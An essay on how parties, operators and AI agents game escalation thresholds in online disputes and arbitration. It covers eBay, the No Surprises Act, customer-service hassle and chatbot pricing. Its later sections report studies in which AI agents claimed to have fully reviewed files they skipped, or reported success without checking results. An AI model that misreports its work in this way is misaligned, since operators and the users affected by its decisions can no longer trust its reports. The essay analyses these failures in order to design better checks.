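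She has changed her behaviour to fit the limit, but she isn't gaming it, because the amount at stake really has fallen to $10,000. Filing separate claims of $6,000 for the roof and $5,500 for the ceiling below it would be gaming, since the roofer could still lose the whole $11,500.

The answer is less clear if the court uses the limit to keep out complicated cases, because a $90,000 building dispute doesn't become simpler when the claimant asks for only $10,000. But then the court has chosen a poor measure of complexity, and the claimant has done nothing dishonest by accepting less.

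### What eBay's users tried

According to Rule, users tested each new eBay system for ways to exploit it as soon as it launched. Letting either party escalate alone kept sellers from blocking a decision by stonewalling, but it also let buyers use escalation as a threat. A seller may pay a weak claim to keep the buyer from asking eBay to step in, because losing the dispute would hurt the seller's rating.

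Some sellers completed a sale, then told eBay that it had fallen through so that eBay would refund its fee. Del Duca and colleagues put that fee at 1 to 2 per cent of the price, or at most $1.60 on Ruth's grinder, but a seller with thousands of sales could repeat the trick. eBay began asking the buyer to confirm each cancellation. This is a good check because the buyer gets no share of the refund, and $1.60 is too little to be worth a bribe. However, honest sellers can lose money, because a buyer who backs out of a purchase may ignore the request to confirm, and the seller then can't recover the fee this way.

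eBay's scheme for challenging car buyers' unfair reviews cost dealers $130 per filing, which left room for modest extortion. Suppose a buyer threatens a bad review that would cost a dealer $1,000 in sales, and the scheme's outside evaluators discount 80 per cent of unfair reviews. Fighting costs the dealer $130 plus a 20 per cent chance of losing $1,000, or $330 on average. A dealer who considers only this sale will therefore give in to a demand for $300.

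Rule's team also worried that bad sellers would file repeatedly to clean their records. So when a seller won, eBay left the review on the page but removed it from the seller's score and added a note that an independent evaluator had found it unwarranted. Buyers could count the notes and judge the seller for themselves, but a seller who has met three extortionate buyers looks much the same as one who abuses the process.

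The scheme was modelled on the procedure for disputes over internet domain names, which had a problem with forum shopping. Complainants chose which organisation would decide the case, and Rule writes that they all went to the one they thought friendliest to complainants. eBay used three organisations and assigned cases to them in rotation. Rule's team expected each to keep its results close to those of the other two. That doesn't guarantee good decisions, because if two are too lenient, the third has a reason to be too lenient as well. Rotation also prevents a party from choosing evaluators who know about gearboxes. But it gives each organisation a similar mix of cases, so eBay could treat a large difference in results as evidence that one was too harsh or too lenient.

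### A truce that encouraged fights

From 2004 to 2008, an eBay buyer and seller could agree to withdraw their negative reviews of each other. This was meant to reward sellers who fixed a buyer's problem. But a seller could also answer a deserved negative review with an undeserved one, then offer to withdraw it if the buyer did the same. No human decided these disputes, but researchers have measured the gaming unusually well.

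*Conflict Resolution vs. Conflict Escalation in Online Markets* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2015) examined 573,567 eBay transactions from June 2007. Sellers who had retaliated against a negative review asked for a mutual withdrawal in 39 per cent of cases, compared with 16 per cent of sellers who had left no review. Retaliation didn't help these sellers, because their requests succeeded less often. Buyers may have refused out of anger, even though refusing meant keeping a bad review themselves. Or sellers who retaliate may just be worse at negotiating.

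The researchers then ran a laboratory market in which 248 people traded over 60 rounds, with a new random partner each round. Where both sides could leave reviews, buyers paid 80 per cent of the time without the withdrawal option and 57 per cent with it. The average quality that sellers delivered fell from 43 to 33 per cent of the maximum. The option did harm before any dispute began, because traders who expected to bargain away a bad review had less reason to behave well.

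When only buyers could leave reviews, the option had a much smaller effect on quality, which could have been due to chance. *Fixing feedback revision rules in online markets* (Bolton, Breuer and colleagues, 2023) found that letting each trader withdraw a review without the other's agreement reduced the gaming and increased cooperation. When a rule requires both sides to agree, each can withhold its agreement. Such a rule is safe for a pause in proceedings, because the case moves on to a ruling if either side refuses, but dangerous when refusing keeps the other side stuck.

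### Bargaining with a ruling in sight

The prospect of a ruling also affects honest negotiators. Suppose Ruth is asking for $80, Karel is offering $20, and both expect the employee to split the difference. The award will be $50. If Karel raises his offer to $40 and Ruth doesn't accept, the award rises to $60, so his concession costs him $10. If he withdraws his offer, the award falls to $40. Ruth also loses money if she lowers her demand and Karel doesn't accept. Each of them does best to concede nothing, and a dispute they could have settled goes to the employee.

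Hiding the offers from the employee removes this incentive, since she can't split a difference she doesn't know. But blind bidding, where software does the splitting, has the same problem. Suppose Ruth would accept $60 and Karel would pay $64. If they bid those figures, they settle at $62. If she bids $80 to pull the midpoint up and he bids $50 to pull it down, the gap is 37.5 per cent of her demand. With a settlement band of 30 per cent, the software reports no deal, although any price from $60 to $64 would have suited them both.

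Final-offer arbitration is the best-known proposed remedy. Each side submits one figure, and the arbitrator must choose one or the other. If the employee thinks $55 is fair, Karel pays Ruth's figure of $80, because it is closer to $55 than his $20. If he had offered $35, he would have won and paid that instead. Extreme offers become risky, so both sides should move towards the middle and, in theory, settle more often.

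Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues tested this in the laboratory in *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems* (1990; published in *Econometrica* in 1992). They drew the arbitrator's idea of a fair award from a common distribution to compare the two procedures under equal uncertainty. Final-offer arbitration produced at least as many disputes as conventional arbitration, possibly because a party with a moderate final offer is comfortable letting the arbitrator choose. But because the fair awards came from a fixed distribution, we can probably infer little from the experiment about arbitrators who move towards whatever the parties offer.

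In the laboratory, people settled much more often when there was no arbitration and both sides lost everything if they disagreed. A marketplace can't get the same result by abolishing rulings, because Karel already has Ruth's $80 and an impasse would hurt only her.

Bargainers also settled more often when conventional awards were less predictable, which suggests that they disliked risk. Consistent rulings may therefore bring more disputes to the employee. But unpredictable rulings put the most pressure on the person who would be hurt most by losing, so it seems better to publish typical outcomes and accept some extra cases.

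### Final offers by the million

The United States has used final-offer arbitration on a very large scale since 2022. Under the No Surprises Act, patients no longer pay certain unexpected bills from doctors and hospitals outside their insurer's network. If the insurer and the provider can't agree on a price, either can take the dispute to an arbitrator, who picks one of their two offers.

Officials expected about 17,000 disputes a year, but *The No Surprises Act IDR Process*, by Hoadley, Watts and colleagues, reports that the parties had filed 4.8 million by the end of 2025. In the first half of that year, providers started 99.9 per cent of the disputes and won 88 per cent of the decisions. If both sides had moved towards the price they expected arbitrators to favour, the results should have been much closer to even.

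Part of the explanation is that many insurers never made an offer. Defaults, where only one side had submitted an offer and paid its fees, accounted for 22 per cent of decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *No Surprises Act (NSA) Independent Dispute Resolution (IDR) Process Data Analysis* (2025) attributes most of the rise in providers' success between 2023 and 2024 to insurers' defaults.

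Insurers accuse providers and their agents of filing large numbers of ineligible disputes to overwhelm the system and win by default. Arbitrators found 17 per cent of disputes ineligible in the first half of 2025, but that doesn't show intent. Federal judges have dismissed several of the insurers' lawsuits, and appeals are under way. According to HFMA's *New data on No Surprises Act IDR cases show providers won often*, one judge thought it more plausible that the insurer had "a consistent practice of submitting lowball offers".

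Final-offer arbitration penalises a bad offer in one dispute, but a party with thousands of cases at once can profit from lowball offers even if it loses every dispute. Suppose a fair price for a scan is $200 and an insurer pays $100 for each of 1,000 scans. Providers dispute 100 of those payments and win every time, so the insurer has to pay $300 for each disputed scan plus $600 in fees. Each lost dispute costs it $700 more than paying the fair price would have, or $70,000 in all. But the insurer saves $100 on each of the other 900 scans, or $90,000, so it still gains $20,000. It would lose money only if providers disputed more than 125 scans, which gives them a reason to file in bulk.

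Officials found that many parties were also bypassing meaningful negotiation, with some notices covering thousands of items, according to *8 No Surprises Act shake-ups physicians need to know* in Becker's ASC Review. A 2026 rule will make the parties negotiate through the government's portal, where officials can see whether anyone has replied.

The same rule cuts the administrative fee from $115 to $15 per party, partly to help small and rural providers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Agencies Finalize Overhaul of No Surprises Act Dispute Resolution Process*. eBay used a high fee to discourage filing, but the government is lowering its fee while already handling a very large number of disputes. The arbitrator still charges a separate, larger fee, which the winner gets back. If that fee is $500 and a provider expects to lose 15 per cent of the time, its average cost per dispute falls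 from $190 to $90. A fee that only the loser pays discourages weak cases but does little to deter a provider that usually wins.

Forum shopping is also a concern, because the party filing the dispute names the arbitrator it prefers, though the other side can object. Since providers file nearly all disputes, an arbitrator who wants more work has a reason to please them. Pifer Parduhn (2026) reports in *CMS ousts 2 No Surprises arbiters as critics question impartiality* that the government refused to recertify two arbitration organisations in November 2026, and that insurers welcomed the decision. Assigning arbitrators by rotation would remove the incentive to please providers without anyone having to prove bias.

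A comparison with Virginia suggests that the rules matter. The state's own system handled 252 cases between May 2024 and May 2025, while parties filed more than 34,000 Virginia cases in the federal system. Providers won 45 per cent of the state cases, compared with 85 per cent of federal cases nationally in 2024. Anthem, an insurer that is suing providers, attributes the differences to the state's guardrails. But the two systems may receive different kinds of bills, so the guardrails may not explain all of the difference.

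### Just below the limit

If people adjust their cases to fit a threshold, the cases should pile up just on the favourable side of it, which economists call bunching. Dharmapala (2022) looked for bunching among American companies, which face stricter securities rules once outside investors hold at least $75 million of their shares. The study found no detectable bunching below $75 million from 1993 to 2002, but did find it after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 added costly requirements for companies above the threshold.

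Canadian bankruptcy filings show the same response. After a reform made insolvent debtors repay more if their surplus income exceeded $200, some reported slightly less than $200. Manipulation accounted for 7.9 per cent of the filings just below the cut-off.

These examples involve companies and debtors rather than people in a dispute, but a marketplace could run the same test. Suppose its agent can refund up to $50 without an employee's approval. If claims between $40 and $45 and between $55 and $60 each number about 200 a month, there should also be about 200 between $45 and $50. If there are 320 instead, roughly 120 buyers may have adjusted their claims to avoid review.

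The count alone doesn't show that they were gaming the limit. A buyer who claims $49 may be owed $55 and accept less to get the money today, as the homeowner in California did, or may be owed nothing and commit fraud because no employee will look. The marketplace has to review a sample of the claims between $45 and $50 to tell these cases apart.

Raising a claim limit means fewer people have to give up part of a claim. In March 2026, the most the Civil Resolution Tribunal can award in damages over an intimate image rose from $5,000 to $75,000, so someone with $40,000 of harm can now bring the whole claim there. But a higher limit can change who uses a system. Ontario raised its small claims limit from $10,000 to $25,000 in 2010. Niblett and Yoon (2017), in *Unintended Consequences*, found that plaintiffs from richer neighbourhoods then displaced those from poorer ones, with the sharpest fall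 among plaintiffs from the poorest tenth of neighbourhoods.

### Should the parties know the threshold?

eBay kept its automatic first appeal against unpaid-item strikes secret, which had an obvious advantage. If everyone had known about it, buyers could have bid as a joke without worrying about a strike. The policy was affordable because most people who appealed believed that they needed a reason.

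The buyers harmed were those who assumed an appeal was hopeless and never filed one. Sellers could also be unaware of how easily an appeal would remove a strike they issued.

Secrets like this tend to leak, too. Del Duca and colleagues described the automatic appeal in 2014, and Rule described it again in 2017. Someone who trades every day is more likely to hear about it than an occasional buyer, so secrecy helps the repeat players it should restrain.

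eBay could have announced the policy and limited it to one free removal per account per year. Some people would have exploited it once, and determined cheats would have opened new accounts. But the buyers who most needed the amnesty would have known about it.

The operator should publish how to reach a person, the deadlines and any limit on the amount, but it can reasonably keep its fraud checks secret. Knowing that software compares serial numbers would greatly help someone planning to film the wrong grinder, and Ruth loses nothing by not knowing it. If a check blocks an honest claim, the claimant still needs to know that she can ask for an employee.

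Random escalation is a compromise, because the operator can publish the odds without revealing which cases it will pick. Suppose an employee reviews one in ten claims below $50 and always spots a false one. A cheat who files a false claim for $49 has a 90 per cent chance of getting the money, worth $44.10 on average. The cheat will lose on average if being caught costs more than $441, perhaps because the marketplace closes a valuable account. If only one claim in fifty is reviewed, the penalty has to exceed about $2,400. Random review therefore deters established users but does little to stop someone with a new account and nothing to lose.

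Randomness can also remove the sharp cutoff that causes bunching. The marketplace could set each claim's percentage chance of review equal to its value in dollars, so that a $49 claim has a 49 per cent chance, a $51 claim has 51 per cent, and any claim of $100 or more always goes to an employee. Reducing a claim by $2 would then barely change its chance of review.

Gensler and Michalski (2024), in *Altered Stakes*, consider lotteries as one alternative to the minimum claim that American federal courts require in many cases under state law. The natural objection is that a lottery treats identical cases differently. If Ruth and her neighbour each have an $80 claim, Ruth might get an employee while her neighbour gets the agent. That would be unfair if the draw were the only way to reach a person. The draw is much easier to defend if it only adds reviews and both of them can still ask for one.

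### Complaints that take minutes to write

Writing a complaint used to take enough effort to keep many disputes from escalating. Suppose Ruth has a 30 per cent chance of winning $80, which is worth $24 on average. If the complaint takes two hours and she values her time at $15 an hour, it costs her $30 and isn't worth filing. If a chatbot helps her finish it in ten minutes, the cost falls to $2.50 and she files.

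A person who makes a complaint isn't gaming escalation if the complaint is true. The effort of writing a complaint used to be a barrier, but it was never a good one, because it favoured people who write easily over people with strong cases. An employee still has to read what the person sends, however.

The best figures come from American federal courts. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) analysed about 2.8 million civil cases filed since late 2007. The share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 11.3 per cent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to 16.9 per cent afterwards. These plaintiffs filed 6,423 cases in an average quarter, up from 4,152, while filings by plaintiffs with lawyers fell slightly.

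Cohen-Sasson estimated how many self-represented plaintiffs had used AI by looking for typical features of AI writing in complaints from two large categories of case. After allowing for false alarms, the method flagged 13.9 per cent of the complaints written without a court form. If that share held for every self-represented plaintiff, about 890 cases a quarter would involve AI writing, well short of the increase of nearly 2,300. AI may also have helped people in ways the method can't detect, such as by explaining how to file, but the study doesn't show that AI caused the increase.

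Courts dismissed 61 per cent of the flagged complaints and 54 per cent of the others. This doesn't necessarily mean that AI writes worse complaints, because people bring weaker claims when filing becomes easier, as Ruth did, and we should then expect more dismissals even if the writing improves. The flagged complaints came disproportionately from first-time filers, which is some evidence against blaming a few people who sue constantly.

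Claims and complaints have grown similarly in Britain, where the cause is even less certain. Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims* reports that the backlog of individual claims grew by 55 per cent to 64,000 in the year to March 2026. EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026) reports that the backlog was about 70,000 by the end of June, but that judges described AI's contribution as anecdotal. Complaints to The Property Ombudsman, which handles disputes with British property businesses, were more than 50 per cent higher in the first half of 2026 than in the same period of 2024. *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes* (Loc, 2026) lists AI as a factor alongside housing reform and greater awareness of consumer rights.

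An operator can protect its employees' time without knowing whether a person or a chatbot wrote a complaint. A 200-word limit works equally well on both, provided the parties can attach their evidence. Mass filing needs a different remedy, because a program can write 1,000 short complaints as easily as one. The marketplace could take a $5 deposit and return it unless the employee finds that the claim was dishonest. Ruth would get hers back even if she lost, while someone who filed 1,000 false claims would risk $5,000.

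## How operators and agents distort escalation

The marketplace can rewrite its rules, which Ruth and Karel can only work around. It also pays for the employee's time and sometimes for the refund, so it may gain from fewer escalations even when its users lose more than it saves.

### Who pays for a mistake

With a $15 review and a $60 mistake, the marketplace should escalate any claim that its agent has less than a 75 per cent chance of getting right. But most of the $60 falls on Ruth or Karel. Suppose the marketplace bears only $20 of it, mainly in lost custom. A manager who counts only the company's own costs will escalate when

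*p* < 1 − 15/20 = 25 per cent.

The agent would then keep claims that it is more likely to get wrong than right. If the company bore less than $15 of each mistake, the manager would never escalate anything.

Take 1,000 claims whose chances of a correct decision run evenly from 50 to 100 per cent, and assume that employees make no mistakes:

| | Threshold of 75% | Threshold of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews, paid by the marketplace | $7,500 | $0 |
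| Marketplace's share of mistakes | $1,250 | $5,000 |
| Users' share of mistakes | $2,500 | $10,000 |
| Total | $11,250 | $15,000 |

The lower threshold saves the marketplace $3,750 and costs its users $7,500. The manager can truthfully report that automation has cut costs, because the users' losses don't appear in the company's accounts.

The incentive is stronger if the marketplace pays refunds from its own guarantee fund. If its agent wrongly refuses Ruth, correcting the mistake costs the company $95 ($15 for the employee and $80 for the refund). If the agent wrongly pays her, the company loses $80 and has a strong reason to find out why. It will therefore tend to look for wrongful payments and not wrongful refusals.

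The prospect of repeat business, however, gives operators a reason to make escalation easy. eBay buyers who filed a dispute went on to spend more than buyers who hadn't, although that comparison can't show that the dispute was the cause. Rule adds that the difference was much larger for buyers filing their first dispute, and that it disappeared if they went to their credit card company instead. A marketplace that believes these figures should want new buyers to find its dispute process easily. Rule needed such figures because eBay's executives were unlikely to approve a project unless its projected financial benefits exceeded its cost.

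### Why a company might want escalation to be unpleasant

Dukes and Zhu (2019), in *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers*, argue that hassle can be profitable for a company. In their model, a first-level agent, such as a call-centre operator, can pay a dissatisfied customer only a limited amount. To get more, the customer has to go to a manager, which takes extra time and effort. She will do this only if she expects the extra money to outweigh the hassle. If she decides not to, the company keeps any extra money the manager would have paid her.

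Suppose a company owes refunds to 1,000 customers, spread evenly between $20 and $100. First-level agents can pay $20, managers pay in full, and each customer would give up $30 to avoid the hassle of reaching a manager. The 375 customers owed less than $50 take the $20, which is $15 less on average than they are owed. The company saves $5,625 in refunds and another $5,625 by avoiding 375 reviews at $15 each. The other 625 customers get their full refunds but lose $18,750 worth of time and patience, none of which goes to the company.

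Hassle also deters people with false claims, as the University of Minnesota notes in its summary of the research. If a manager catches 70 per cent of false claims, someone falsely claiming $80 can expect to gain only $18 (30 per cent of the remaining $60) by going beyond the first $20, so the $30 hassle stops them. But it also stops an honest customer who is owed $45. Hassle sorts people by how much they stand to gain and how much trouble they can tolerate, and honesty affects only the possible gain.

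Some people also find the process harder than others do. *Why is customer service so bad?* (2019), a plain-language article about the model, cites studies and surveys suggesting that women, African Americans and Latinos may face higher hassle costs with customer service. If the hassle costs one buyer $70 instead of $30, she will abandon an $80 claim that Ruth would pursue. A company whose customers face more hassle will see fewer escalations and might mistake this for satisfaction.

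The model works even if managers are honest. *Exploiting Hassle Costs by Tiered Customer Complaint Management* (Dukes, 2016), a talk abstract on the same idea, describes a structure that minimises payouts while still honouring legitimate complaints. The company can pay everyone who persists and save money on the rest. This assumes that customers have some idea of what a manager would pay, and that those who give up don't take their business elsewhere. Zhu told a newspaper that companies competing for market share often prioritise customer service, according to RetailWire. The argument is therefore strongest where customers can't switch to another company.

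Dukes and Zhu had human agents in mind, but an AI agent with a $20 limit can fill the same role. It also removes one of the checks on the company, the cost of imposing hassle. Keeping a customer on the phone for another half-hour used to cost the company half an hour of wages, while a chatbot can keep her typing for almost nothing.

### Hidden numbers, loops and silence

The article on the model describes call-centre agents who could only replace an item or report the status of an order. They told any caller who insisted on a refund to ring the American headquarters during normal business hours. Customers could reach someone with authority, but only by starting again. The eBay seller whose case reached the British ombudsman fared worse, because eBay contradicted itself about whether she could appeal.

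Chatbots can also keep customers in repetitive exchanges that resolve nothing. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Customer service chatbots* (2026), a bill analysis, calls this "chatbot purgatory" and warns that it particularly harms people disputing a transaction or a debt. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) quotes the bill's author, who said that automated systems often repeat scripted answers or disconnect calls without resolving anything. It also cites a company's survey of 594 consumers, in which 81 per cent would rather wait a minute or more for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately.

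A trade union sponsored the bill, and these accounts don't show how common such loops are or whether any company builds them on purpose. Intent may not matter much, because even if a loop begins as an ordinary fault, a company that saves $15 whenever a customer gives up has little reason to fix it quickly.

Companies can also add mandatory steps. EU legislators found that consumers in some markets had to complete several before they could take a complaint to an outside body, or had to prove that they had contacted a particular part of the trader's after-sales service. Each step may look reasonable, but together they can discourage people from continuing. If 80 per cent of the customers who reach each of four steps complete it, only 41 per cent complete all four.

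Silence requires even less of the company, and it was enough to block a complaint on the EU's former dispute platform.

### Laws against obstruction

The European Parliament and Council's *Amending Directive 2013/11/EU on Alternative Dispute Resolution for Consumer Disputes* (2025), which also introduced the right to have a person review an automated outcome, covers both compulsory stages and silence. A dispute body can still turn Ruth away if she never tried to settle the matter with the trader, but it shouldn't refuse her for failing to complete a disproportionate internal procedure. Companies can keep their extra stages, but those stages become much less effective at keeping complaints in-house. The directive doesn't define "disproportionate", so dispute bodies and national authorities will have to decide how many steps are too many.

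The directive gives traders 20 working days, or at most 30, to tell the dispute body whether they will take part. They don't have to answer the complaint itself, and can comply by writing "no". Ruth would at least learn within about six weeks whether the trader will take part. National law must set the consequences of not replying, so a country could penalise silence heavily.

Spain's customer service law goes further than the directive and applies sooner, since countries needn't apply the directive before 2028. The law took effect on 28 December 2025, and companies have until 28 December 2026 to comply, according to KPMG (2026). It covers large companies and providers of basic services such as energy, water and transport. Under the text in Spain's official gazette (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2025), a customer talking to a chatbot must be able to ask for a person at any point. Companies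 must answer 95 per cent of these requests in under three minutes on average, which leaves the slowest 5 per cent without a limit. They generally have 15 working days to resolve a complaint, can't send a generic refusal, and can't close a case because their own deadline has passed. If compliance is disputed, the company must prove that it complied.

California's governor signed the chatbot bill on 28 September 2026, as Newsroom America's *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026) reports. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to businesses with more than $500 million in revenue, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). These businesses must make a good-faith effort to connect a customer to a person within 15 minutes of a request, or book an appointment. The version that the Senate committee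 analysed in June required them to set the appointment within one business day. Opponents included banking and technology associations. One group, InternetWorks, objected that the bill treated a free app, a paid subscription and an online marketplace alike.

Wilson (2026) reported in July, in *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot*, that EU shoppers would "soon" be able to ask for a human, so the right was not yet in force.

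The Spanish and Californian laws mainly guarantee contact with a human, which isn't the same as escalation, since the first-level agents in Dukes and Zhu's model are human too. A company could answer every call within three minutes and still connect each caller to someone who can't authorise a refund. Spain's law comes closer by letting a dissatisfied customer ask for a supervisor or a quality department, during the same call if possible and otherwise on the same working day, but the published text doesn't require that the supervisor be able to grant the refund. A law requiring one named person with the authority to grant it would help Ruth more than a shorter wait.

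Penalties also have to be likely enough to matter. The June version of California's bill set them at up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one, and only public prosecutors could bring a case. In the example of the 1,000 refunds, each customer who gives up saves the company $30 on average. If each of these cases counts as a violation, a $10,000 penalty outweighs the saving only if prosecutors penalise at least one case in 333. A company also has a defence if it used "commercially reasonable" standards designed to achieve compliance.

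### When giving up counts as success

Many companies buy their customer-service agent from a vendor, and the vendor's pricing creates further incentives. Fin, an AI agent from the software company Intercom, costs $0.99 per successful outcome beyond a monthly allowance. Intercom counts a conversation as resolved if the customer writes "that helped". It also does so if the customer gets an answer and then writes nothing for 24 hours, which Fin's pricing page calls an "assumed resolution". Intercom generally doesn't charge if the customer asks for a person.

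Suppose 1,000 customers contact such an agent. Of these, 250 confirm that it helped, 450 leave without saying whether it did, and 300 ask for a person. The reported resolution rate is 70 per cent. If 150 of the 450 gave up in frustration, the agent helped 55 per cent of customers. Now suppose the company makes the button for reaching a person harder to find, and 100 of the 300 who wanted a person leave instead. The reported rate rises to 80 per cent, although the agent hasn't helped anyone new.

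Fin has some protections against this. By default, it passes a visibly frustrated customer to a person without charge, and Intercom cancels the charge if a customer returns to the same conversation for more help. But if a customer gives up and doesn't return, the case still counts as a success.

An agent's wrong answer can be recorded as a success even after an employee corrects it. A business user of Fin, posting as bosbeest (2025), complained in *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design* that staff sometimes corrected a wrong answer before the customer could ask for a person, and that Fin still counted and billed this as an assumed resolution. This is one user's account, but it fits Fin's published rules, which count a conversation as resolved if an employee joins after Fin has answered and the customer hasn't asked for more help.

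PYMNTS reports that Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes. This is fairer to the company buying the service, which doesn't pay twice for one complaint. But Zendesk then earns more when fewer conversations reach a human, so both Zendesk and that company may prefer an agent that rarely escalates.

Satisfaction surveys can avoid the problem of silent customers, but they are also easy to distort. eBay's satisfaction scores mostly reflected who had won their case. Rule found that the company could raise the scores by automatically paying more claims or by closing cases without finding anyone at fault, so that nobody lost. The improvement soon disappeared if the payments stopped.

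If 90 per cent of winners and 30 per cent of losers say they are satisfied, and half of all buyers win, the satisfaction score is 60 per cent. Paying 70 per cent of buyers raises it to 72 per cent, even if every extra payment is a mistake. Some decisions should also leave people unhappy. Rule's team did not object when someone reported a bad experience after eBay closed their account for repeated, deliberate violations.

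The timing of a survey also matters. A buyer who doesn't yet know that her refund will never come may give a polite chatbot a good rating. Spain's law bans satisfaction surveys before the company has resolved the complaint, which is a sensible rule and easy to follow.

### Rewarding an agent for finishing

A developer who trains or tests an agent has to choose how many points an escalation earns. Suppose a correct decision earns one point, while a wrong decision and an escalation both earn nothing. If the agent's chance of being right is *p*, deciding earns *p* points on average and escalating earns none. The agent therefore scores highest by deciding every case, even one it has only a 10 per cent chance of getting right.

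Penalising only mistakes instead encourages the agent to escalate. If a wrong decision loses a point and everything else scores zero, an agent with probability *p* of being right loses 1 − *p* points on average by deciding and nothing by escalating. It therefore does best by escalating every case in which it is not certain.

Suppose two agents would each get 80 of 100 claims right if they decided them all. The bold agent does decide them all. The selective agent escalates the 30 claims it is least sure of, 15 of which it would have got wrong. A third, timid agent escalates everything. Each review costs $15, each mistake costs $60, and the employees who review escalated claims are always right.

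| | Bold | Selective | Timid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions by the agent | 80 | 65 | 0 |
| Wrong decisions by the agent | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Escalations | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| Score for correct decisions only | **80** | 65 | 0 |
| Score for mistakes only | −20 | −5 | **0** |
| Total cost | $1,200 | **$750** | $1,500 |

A different agent comes first under each way of scoring, and the selective agent, which can identify the claims it is likely to get wrong, comes first only on total cost. It still has the lowest total cost if employees decide a tenth of escalated claims wrongly, which raises its total to $930 and the timid agent's to $2,100. A company that compares products by the share of disputes they resolve correctly on their own will therefore buy the bold agent and pay $450 more per 100 claims.

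It is harder to show how far such rewards explain the behaviour of today's agents. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, cite research suggesting that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes, can make it more sensitive to what it believes graders reward, sometimes leading it to put completing the task ahead of honesty. Smyth and colleagues measured how often agents say they have finished work that they haven't, but didn't vary the training.

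### Claiming work that nobody did

Smyth and colleagues gave twelve models five reviewing jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service or checking a collection of mathematical proofs. Each job's files could easily fit in the agent's memory at once. The prompts asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review. The researchers counted a file as read if even one line unique to it appeared in the log of the agent's actions.

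By this lenient test, the agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs, or 68 per cent. In 409 of the 774, the agent claimed a complete review. In another 213 it didn't disclose the gap, and in only 152 did it admit to one. Four of the models show how much this varied:

| Model | Runs covering every file | Incomplete runs | Incomplete runs in which the agent admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
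| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 53 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 59 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 61 | 25 |
| Grok 4.6 | 18 | 82 | 20 |

The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them about 1.8 times as often as agents that had covered every file. Requiring agents to delegate parts of the job to other agents improved coverage, but most reviews that were still incomplete remained misleading.

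Deciding a refund differs from reviewing code, and Ruth's file is much shorter than a software project, but an agent that skips Karel's film and reports having watched it would still undermine the threshold. Suppose an agent skips one of the two films in a quarter of claims, and is right on 60 per cent of those claims and 90 per cent of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 82.5 per cent. If it expresses the same confidence every time, a marketplace that corrects this confidence from past results will set it at that figure, which is above the threshold of 75 per cent, and no claim will escalate. If ordinary software checks the log for skipped films, the marketplace can send those claims to an employee or make the agent watch the film.

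Agents can also misjudge work they have actually done. *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of agents that carry out AI research, describes one that reported "Pipeline is in strong state" when its method scored about 17 and the standard method scored 3,395. The agent made such predictions after changing its code or starting a job, without checking any results. A threshold based on the agent's own assessment would have let this work through because that assessment was wrong.

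Asking a second agent to look for faults reduces overconfidence somewhat. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, reviewing agents asked whether a solution was correct gave a high chance of success to 72 per cent of failed programming solutions. When they were told to find bugs first, that share fell to 45 per cent, but the price of a review rose from 23 to 52 cents. For the GPT model, the instruction lowered every estimate by about the same amount, and a correction based on past results would have worked better. For the Gemini and Claude models, it seemed to lower estimates more for failed solutions, though the samples were too small to be sure.

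Agreement between models was poor evidence of accuracy. Before any work began, the three models in that study agreed in 87 per cent of cases on whether a task would succeed, but only 13 per cent of those shared predictions were right. A marketplace that escalates only when two models disagree could miss most of its agent's mistakes.

Users report overconfidence less often than these experiments might suggest. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how agents fail their users, classed 3.6 per cent of user reports as unwarranted certainty and 0.5 per cent as agents rating their own work too highly. Other failures may bother people more. But users can report only the false claims they notice, and an agent that says it has read everything gives them little reason to check.

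### Who could correct this

Independent audits are the most direct remedy, because they can find mistakes that an operator has no reason to look for. Spain's law requires most of the companies it covers to hire an accredited auditor every year and publish the results on their websites. It exempts financial companies, which it leaves to their own supervisors. The auditor verifies that each of the company's measurements is within 5 per cent of the true value. But these measurements concern the quality of service, such as how quickly someone answers, so a company could pass while wrongly refusing thousands of refunds. Regulators could have auditors also draw a random sample of closed complaints and decide them again. Regulators should also assign the auditors, since a firm that the company chooses and pays may worry about losing a client.

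A company could have someone who doesn't hold the review budget set the threshold. That person wouldn't be tempted to save money on reviews, but may order far too many. It would probably be better to charge one manager for both reviews and mistakes. If an audit suggests that 10 per cent of 9,500 unescalated claims were decided wrongly, the company would take $57,000 from that manager's budget (950 mistakes at $60 each). The manager would then gain by finding the threshold with the lowest total cost. The auditors would have to report to someone else, because each mistake they missed would save the manager money.

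Reversal rates are easy to publish, but a company can manipulate them. Suppose employees overturn 200 of 500 escalated decisions, or 40 per cent. The company can halve this figure by encouraging another 500 people with hopeless cases to escalate, or by pressing employees to uphold 100 decisions that they would have reversed. The rate is useful only alongside the number of escalations and the error rate in an independent sample of the other cases.

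Scoring an agent or a manager by total cost avoids most of these distortions, as long as mistakes are priced honestly. If the marketplace can enter $20 instead of $60, its threshold returns to 25 per cent. The price has to include what users lose, so a regulator or another outside body should set or at least approve it. A company can impose similar terms on a vendor without any new law, for example by refusing to pay for assumed resolutions that an audit finds to be wrong. But it won't do so if it also gains when customers give up.

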